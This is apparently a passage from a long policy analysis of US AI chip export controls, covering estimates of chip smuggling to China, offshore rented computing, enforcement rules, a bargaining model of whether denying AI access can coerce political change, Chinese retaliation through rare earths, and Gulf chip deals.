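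Later enforcement stopped some of this trade and rerouted some. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's war industry. Banks in Turkey, the Emirates and China then turned away many Russian customers, and traders looked for smaller banks and more middlemen. Caspian Post's *How Russia Uses the South Caucasus to Circumvent Sanctions* says that trade through Armenia almost stopped in 2025, and attributes much of the decline to Armenia's warmer relations with Washington. But a 2026 report described by IntelliNews found that shipments of some of the most sensitive goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025.

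If the Armenian account is right, Washington got the result by offering a friendly government something it wanted in return for a limited concession. This kind of leverage over a transit country can work even when pressure on the target government fails.

### How many chips reach China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling. It counts chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. Its middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

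Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which together alleged the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that number to allow for false accusations and shipments that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Most of the uncertainty comes from the scaling, which depends on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If 150,000 chips in known cases reached China, the true total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, 600,000 at 25%, and under 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI considered that whole range of rates plausible and got a middle estimate of 530,000.

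Epoch AI then estimated the black market inside China by multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, who were easier to find because selling these chips is legal in China. This method gave about 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results of the two methods, which produced a narrower range than either had alone. That range may be somewhat too narrow, because both methods rely partly on the same press reports and could be wrong in the same direction.

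Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. A ChinaTalk analyst extended that work and estimated a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI also borrowed part of its method from CNAS. For comparison, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign chip companies at about 460,000 H100 equivalents. If the middle estimates are right, China has obtained more foreign computing from smugglers than from lawful sellers.

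The largest criminal case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Department of Justice accuses several of its employees of diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China through a front company, which bought $2.5 billion of them. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and Epoch AI infers from other passages that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion total did. No court has yet ruled on most of the allegations behind these estimates.

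Trade records offer a partial check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, applied mirror statistics to servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The goods are missing from the exporter's records, whereas in the Russian case they disappeared from the importer's. This makes sense because here the seller is breaking the law. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents, over a quarter of Epoch AI's middle estimate, through Malaysia alone.

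The gap doesn't prove smuggling. Customs services often record imports by the country that made the goods, so a Malaysian server that travelled through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. The customs category for servers also doesn't show which chips they contain. But an innocent explanation is unlikely, because the gap is large and appears in the product and country that investigators already suspected.

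Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips resell in China for perhaps one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. One dealer sold about $50 million of chips for $103 million, and in another case the price rose from $180 million to $230 million. The extra cost lowers the replacement share a little, because a ruler who pays double has less to spend on other things. But the Soviet Union kept buying Western technology even though it also paid at least double.

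Some buyers matter to the state. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists direct purchases by universities and research institutions among three ways that restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* names Tsinghua University among universities with close defence ties that have obtained such chips. It also identifies Chinese companies that claim to resell them to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. The companies' advertisements are weak evidence that sales took place, but China may be starting to help others get around AI restrictions while it is a target itself.

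### Computing that never crosses the border

A Chinese company can also leave the chips abroad and use them there. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models in Malaysian data centres with advanced Nvidia chips and take the models home. Renting computing power this way was generally legal at the time, and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling leaves it out. China therefore had access to more foreign chips than that estimate includes.

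One company, Megaspeed of Singapore, illustrates both problems. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth $4.6 billion or more, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Investigators want to know where the other 50,000 went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore company three weeks after the United States banned sales to firms with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Four days later, in November 2023, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, with no customers and very little money. The Chinese company Alibaba then committed to becoming its main customer.

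Offshore computing is more useful for coercion than smuggled chips are, because a government can still cut it off. If a Chinese laboratory trains its models in Malaysia, Washington can threaten to end its access, but it loses that threat if it shuts the laboratory out immediately. Doing so makes sense if the aim is denial, though a government seeking political change might do better to let the dependence grow.

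Distillation, which copies a hosted model's abilities by training another model on its answers, doesn't require smuggled or rented chips. If the supplier closes the accounts used to collect those answers, the users still have the ones they already collected.

### What Nvidia's chief executive admitted

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had not acknowledged the smuggling before.

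His testimony confirms that smuggling happens but reveals little about its scale. McGuire thinks the hearings' most important purpose was to find out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, and Huang did not give a number. Two days before the Senate hearing, House members had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. According to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026), the committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know".

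Jensen Huang said in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone. That claim serves his interests, but McGuire's account of the supply chain partly supports it. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers.

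### What tighter enforcement can reach

The United States has long had few people to enforce its export controls. CNAS found that the enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of them, had shrunk after adjusting for inflation even as the bureau's duties grew.

In November 2026 the bureau issued a much broader rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains two of its main parts. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. They also need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for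 "significant" is 12 million units of a performance measure on which an H100 scores nearly 16,000. That equals about 760 H100s, while the largest training systems have hundreds of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

This rule closes most of the gap in the law that Anthropic complained about in May 2026. It also lets US officials grant or refuse licences for rented computing. They could in principle attach a political condition to those licences, but the rule contains none. A later administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this one issued it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the controls on rented computing a firmer legal basis.

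Another bill, the Chip Security Act, addresses missing chips by requiring exporters to provide a way to check where advanced chips are, whether or not it is built into the chip. The options include inspections, statements from the buyer, and signals from the chip itself. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

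A House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March, and negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. A data centre that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. The bill also applies only to chips that exporters ship or transfer after the requirement takes effect, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands already in China.

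The governments along the route may matter more than any device. Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it had intercepted a falsely described shipment of servers worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026), less than half of one per cent of the gap in the trade records. The next month Malaysia said it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bankers had by then halted about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres.

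Malaysia has a lot to lose if American chips stop coming, and it can comply without endangering anyone's hold on power. Under bargaining theory, such a target is likely to give in. But the demand concerned customs enforcement, and Washington would use up some of the same goodwill by asking for anything else.

### How little leakage it takes

Despite the leaks described so far, China remains far behind the United States in computing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. This is a considerable success for denial. Coercion is harder, because a ruler deciding whether to give in weighs what he would lose by complying only against the benefits he still lacks.

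Leakage raises s, the replacement share, in the compliance inequality q(1 − s)D > RV. The ruler in the earlier example values full access at 40 and staying in power at 100, and sees a 60 per cent chance that the sender will keep its word. If he had no AI at all, giving in would be worth 0.6 × 40, or 24, to him.

To estimate s from the number of chips a country has, we need to know how much each additional chip is worth. The first chips are probably worth the most, because a government can use a modest number to run downloadable models for its army, police and ministries, whereas training a frontier model takes far more. Suppose full access means having as much computing power as the United States, AI becomes useful to the ruler at about a thousandth of that amount, and each doubling after that adds the same benefit. Going from a thousandth to equality takes ten doublings. A country with one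 twenty-fourth of America's computing power is 4.6 doublings short of equality, so it would have 54 per cent of the benefit.

The table applies this to shares like China's. Smuggled chips are about 3 per cent of the world total in Epoch AI's middle estimate, which leaves about 7 per cent that China bought legally or made.

| Computing the ruler has | Compared with the United States | Replacement share (s) | Gain from giving in |
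|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Smuggled chips only | 1/24 | 0.54 | 11 |
| Legal and home-made chips only | 1/10 | 0.66 | 8 |
| All of these | 1/7 | 0.72 | 7 |

Suppose the sender demands a freer press, and the ruler thinks this would add a 15 per cent risk of losing power, an expected loss of 15. He would agree if he had no AI. He would refuse in all the other rows, even if he had only smuggled chips and the sender had 24 times as much computing power.

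The table also suggests that a perfect crackdown on smuggling would add very little leverage over China. It would raise the ruler's gain from 7 to 8, because the chips he has from other sources already cover the most valuable uses. In a country with no other source of chips, the same crackdown would raise the ruler's gain from 11 to 24 and change that ruler's answer.

These results depend heavily on the assumption about value. If each chip were worth as much as the last, China's computing, a seventh of America's, would replace only 14 per cent of the benefit, so the ruler would gain about 21 by giving in and would accept the demand. If nearly all the value went to whoever had the best AI, as it might in a contest for military superiority, a distant second place would be worth almost nothing, so the leaks would hardly matter. Amodei's 2024 bargain makes most sense under this second assumption.

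A ruler can also decide who gets scarce chips. If he supplies his army and police before provincial hospitals, he can replace most of the AI capabilities he personally values while his country goes without most of AI's potential benefits.

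## What AI export controls have changed since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has asked for money, rare earths, investment and security guarantees in return for advanced AI chips. In its main chip rules and announced chip deals, it has not asked any government to hold elections, stop censoring the press or free its own political prisoners. The controls therefore don't test whether denying AI can coerce political change, but they come closest to showing directly how denial affects a target's capabilities, how the target retaliates and what substitutes it finds.

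### What Washington asked for

In January 2026 the US government published its conditions for selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that the company had already surpassed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse such sales. To qualify, a seller has to show that:

- sales to China will not delay any American customer's order;
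- China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory has checked the chips' performance.

Companies can meet all of these conditions without any change in how Beijing governs.

In 2025 Washington and Beijing traded technology for concessions. That May, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July, after Beijing agreed to approve more exports of rare earths. The same month it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as part of the same bargain. Nvidia later agreed, at Washington's request, to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*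 (2026) puts the government's share of H200 sales at 25 per cent.

By November 2026 Washington also wanted Beijing to buy more farm goods, ease its limits on rare earths and release two Americans it considered wrongfully detained, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, and neither American was free. Of these demands, the prisoner release is closest to the bottom rung of the ladder, but it concerns foreigners, and Washington had not publicly offered chips in exchange.

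The United States does restrict technology exports on human rights grounds, but mostly to particular organisations. In October 2019 the Commerce Department blacklisted 28 Chinese organisations over repression in Xinjiang, including the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. It added a police forensic institute in 2020 for similar reasons, then removed it in November 2023 to get Beijing's cooperation against fentanyl.

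The blacklist has changed at least one company's behaviour. Washington listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, in February 2024 for helping Egypt's government monitor and censor the internet. It removed the company that October, after Sandvine promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries. Sandvine could survive without those customers, and Egypt's rulers did not have to concede anything.

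### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What Washington did | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and to Chinese-owned firms abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips | Tighter |
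| January 2025 | Issued the AI diffusion rule on chip exports worldwide | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Stopped H20 sales to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced the end of the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allowed H200 sales under licence | Looser |
| June 2026 | Made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models | Tighter, until July |
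| November 2026 | Restricted China's remote use of chips abroad | Tighter |

The diffusion rule came closest to a worldwide system of conditional access. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised its aim as giving the best American models and large clusters of chips to places willing to accept certain safety and security measures. JD Supra lists 18 favoured destinations, including the United States itself. All are democracies, but the list omits other democracies, including Poland, Portugal and India. Most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could buy. Their governments could raise those limits by aligning their technology security and export controls with those of the United States, but holding freer elections would not raise them.

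The Biden administration issued the rule in its last week, and the Trump administration announced its repeal before most of it took effect. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the government stopped enforcing the rule's new requirements but kept an older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China. Exporters were so unsure about this that officials published a reminder on Sunday 31 May 2026, which Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) call a rare weekend release.

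On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, described the government's wider approach as a de facto licensing system for AI models. The episode confirms that a government can cut off a hosted model quickly, though in this case the company was American. A foreign government that relied on those models would have learned that it could lose them for almost three weeks because of a dispute it had no part in.

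### What the reversals do to a threat

A ruler who makes a political concession in return for chips needs the supply to last for years. Suppose he sees a 30 per cent chance each year that the US government will cut it off. The chance that it lasts three years is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. The recent record gives him reason to worry. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the government reversed its H20 ban after three months. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed chips to China in November 2026, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter.

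The reversals make coercion more plausible in one way, because Washington has shown that it will lift restrictions in return for sufficient concessions. But it loosened the rules after Beijing withheld rare earths and Nvidia lobbied for sales. Beijing has therefore learned that retaliation and patience can get controls lifted, which could make it harder for Washington to press for reform later.

Divisions in Washington also make American promises harder to believe. The Commerce Department normally drafts export rules, but the announcement of the November rule said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) quotes McGuire, a former State Department official, who concluded that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Congress could also undo a president's offer. After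 Nvidia's chief executive resigned that month, members used the scandal to promote three bills for tighter controls, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026).

Beijing has responded by making its own concessions slowly. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". Each government is keeping something back in case the other changes course. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Small exchanges can survive under such conditions, but a ruler could hardly risk losing office on such uncertain terms.

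### The compute gap

The controls have had their clearest effect on China's production of AI chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire estimates that Huawei will make less than 3 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 if it makes one million chips, his middle case. The widely quoted figure of 4 per cent is his high case, which assumes two million chips.

Epoch AI later reached a similar figure by estimating how much memory Huawei could obtain. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip is also much faster, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce just under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6 per cent within Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

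These figures compare only two companies. China has other chip designers, but so does the United States, including Google and Amazon. The figures also cover only one year's production, so they exclude the foreign chips that China already owns, smuggles in or rents abroad. They use theoretical performance, which probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do in practice because its software is less mature.

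Huawei has also relied on foreign parts. Its best chip in 2025 used processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. If it then has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent. Stockpiles therefore hid part of the controls' effect for years.

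Chinese leaders and companies have admitted to shortages. At a Communist Party study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping spoke of a shortage of "key core technologies" and told officials to "face up to the gap" (quoted in Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint. Companies that want to buy American chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but DeepSeek also made the point in a technical paper explaining its model's limits.

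### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than one might expect from a 25-fold gap in chip production. According to Epoch AI, they have been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind in spring 2026.

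In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in a test of web-page coding. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 thought the headline was wrong in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). On an index that combines many tests and accounts for their difficulty, the best American models had passed K3's level about four to five months earlier. On another index, weighted towards everyday coding and office tasks, the gap was under two months.

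Those figures are measured from when American companies first reached K3's level. A government deciding what it would gain from American AI also needs to know how long it would wait for a Chinese model as good as today's best. Scaling01's central estimate was eight to nine months after the American model's release. Moonshot's next model might have arrived earlier or later than that, and the estimate does not cover the stronger models that American companies released in the autumn.

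Smuggling, rented computing and distillation all help China stay close in AI despite having so few chips, as does using methods that others have already found. Scarce computing also limits how many copies of a model a country can run more than it limits how good its best model is.

### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

Jensen Huang argued that selling chips abroad would help American companies hold off Chinese competitors. Nvidia profits from those sales, but market estimates give his argument some support. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, cites an estimate that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent in the coming years. Another forecast put Chinese suppliers' share of the market for high-end AI chips at about half in 2026. Sales that Nvidia loses can give Chinese companies money for research and customers to test their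 products.

Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, replies that Beijing began its main programmes for chip independence years before 2022. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving American chips "huge, really huge" and rejected the idea that imports would slow China's progress. McGuire thinks Huawei's shortfall shows that the controls are working.

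Much of this dispute disappears once we distinguish buying Chinese chips from making chips as good as American ones. The controls have probably sped up the switch to Chinese chips, because customers who can't rely on Nvidia have to work with Huawei. *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), by the consultancy TechInsights, suggests that tighter limits might push China to commit fully to its own industry. But Huawei can win most of the Chinese market and still fall further behind Nvidia if the controls keep that market short of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

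Forecasts differ most over memory. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, puts China one generation behind and predicts that its leading memory maker will reach the next generation in 2027. Epoch AI puts China two generations behind but expects its shortfall in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, by which time the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. If both are right that China is catching up, American leverage from memory controls will decline within a few years, while leverage from controls on chipmaking tools will last longer.

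Beijing's decisions suggest that lifting the controls would not end its drive for independence. In summer 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips. Later that year they told state-funded data centres to use Chinese ones. McGuire considers the refusal of the H20 a tactic to get better chips. Washington did offer the H200 a few months later, and China bought some, which supports that reading. But a government could reasonably want better American chips now and also want not to need them later. That combination is the worst one for the country imposing the controls, because each shipment gives China time to reduce its dependence.

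American companies have added restrictions of their own. Anthropic announced a ban on Chinese-owned customers in September 2025, and Chhabra told the Senate that December that no other frontier developer had gone as far. Within days of the announcement, the Beijing company Z.ai offered to help Anthropic's customers switch to its models. The US government had blacklisted Z.ai in January 2025, but CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the American frontier. Z.ai's value grew roughly tenfold, to $65 billion, in the six months after it went public. American restrictions may have slowed such companies, but they have also left them with less competition at home.

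### Beijing's retaliation

China has used export controls to coerce the United States more successfully than the United States has used them to coerce China. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used to make magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines.

China's retaliation grew in steps. In July 2023 China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would require licences. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, this time in response to American tariffs, and some carmakers had to stop production within weeks.

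The largest step came that autumn, when Washington extended its blacklist on 29 September to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October, Beijing responded with controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made products containing even traces of Chinese material. On 30 October, Trump and Xi agreed that each side would suspend its new measures for a year. Kilcrease counts the American retreat as a Chinese success.

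Beijing's coercion succeeded, but its demand was limited. American factories could replace few of the magnets quickly, and Washington could comply without risking the president's hold on office. The same pressure would not have worked if Beijing had demanded a change to the American constitution.

The pressure also encourages the target to adapt, as chip controls do. The United States and its allies are paying for new mines and refineries, which will gradually weaken China's hold, but AsiaOne reports that Chinese shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. A country that attached a political demand to AI access would have to expect at least this much retaliation, and probably more, because the targeted ruling party would be defending its own survival.

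### Censorship and repression since 2022

China has not become measurably freer under the chip controls. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave it 9 points out of 100 in every annual report from 2021 to 2025. A score that low had little room to fall, so specific policies are more informative. In 2023 Beijing required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and broadened its anti-espionage law. In July 2025 it introduced a national identity system for internet users, which is officially voluntary. Nothing suggests that the chip controls caused these measures, and the Communist Party had already been tightening its control for a decade.

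In November 2022, weeks after the first controls, people across China protested against Covid-19 lockdowns, and some called for Xi to resign. The government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions in December. The protests, the spread of the virus and the cost of the lockdowns explain this reversal far better than the export controls do, but a dataset that recorded only the controls and the reversal might suggest a connection because they happened so close together.

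The controls also don't cover much of the technology used for repression. They apply to the chips that companies use to train and run large models, but camera systems can recognise faces with far weaker chips. China had built its surveillance network in Xinjiang before 2022. A shortage of advanced chips might still slow newer uses that need a lot of computing, such as having a model read every private message in a province. Nobody has measured whether the shortage has slowed such uses, and police would probably be among the first to get any available chips.

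### What the Gulf monarchies gave for chips

In 2023 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, partly because it feared that China would gain access to them. Both countries later obtained chips by offering security guarantees and investment.

The Emirati company G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, moved first. Under American pressure, it began removing Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and the responsible use of AI. The assurance on responsible use was the closest these deals came to a condition about rights, but it covered how the companies used AI, not how the Emirates was governed.

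In May 2025 President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and announced much larger plans, including an Emirati data-centre campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. The Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to align their rules against the diversion of technology with American ones. Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and in November raised the figure to almost $1 trillion. That same week, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

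Washington did not require either government to loosen its control at home in exchange for chips. In July 2024, three months after the Microsoft deal, an Abu Dhabi court gave 43 people life sentences in a mass trial of government critics. Amnesty International counted at least 345 executions in Saudi Arabia that year, then the most it had ever recorded there.

G42's break with Chinese suppliers is still evidence that AI access can change what a friendly autocracy does. The UAE badly wanted American chips, had few substitutes and could concede without endangering its rulers. It would be the natural place to try a somewhat larger demand, such as the release of named prisoners. But Washington has already used much of its leverage to keep China out and attract investment.

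In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group with similar priorities. Its founding declaration covers secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and computing, and the protection of sensitive technology from "countries of concern". The first participants included Japan, South Korea and Britain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, so members do not need to have elected governments. Amodei's proposed coalition would also share chips among members, but it would require them to reject AI-powered repression. If Pax Silica becomes the main route to AI hardware, its member monarchies will have little reason to accept stricter terms from another coalition.

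### What China can offer a government that Washington refuses

China can supply almost any autocracy with good models, but it can supply far fewer chips. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, so a government can run it on its own computers, where neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Open-weight models can also be cheap. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than a comparable small American model on five of seven tests.

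K3 is large, but a ministry could afford to run it. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. If each parameter takes up four bits, the model needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory. One version of Huawei's newest chip has 144 gigabytes, so ten of them could just hold it. They would cost $200,000 at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes. A working system would need several times as many chips to serve a useful number of people, plus networking and skilled staff, but the total cost would still be small for a national government.

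Chinese chips are a tolerable substitute at this scale. Epoch AI calculates that an earlier Huawei chip had a third of the H100's computing performance at a third of its price. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba and Baidu are also developing AI chips. Selling 5,000 chips to a friendly autocracy would take about 0.3 per cent of Huawei's expected production for 2026.

The government would then depend on China for newer models. Chinese companies could keep those closed, and in May 2026 Anthropic thought they were starting to. K3's release two months later suggests this shift was at least incomplete. Beijing might also ask for something in return, such as votes at the United Nations or access to ports, but it probably wouldn't ask for elections.

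For a poor autocracy that wants AI mainly for its police, army and ministries, Chinese models and a few thousand chips could replace most of what the United States withheld. A Gulf monarchy that hopes to sell computing to the world would probably find American chips harder to replace. McGuire found no large cluster of AI chips outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran at the end of 2025. He calculated that the 35,000 chips planned for the Emirates had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.
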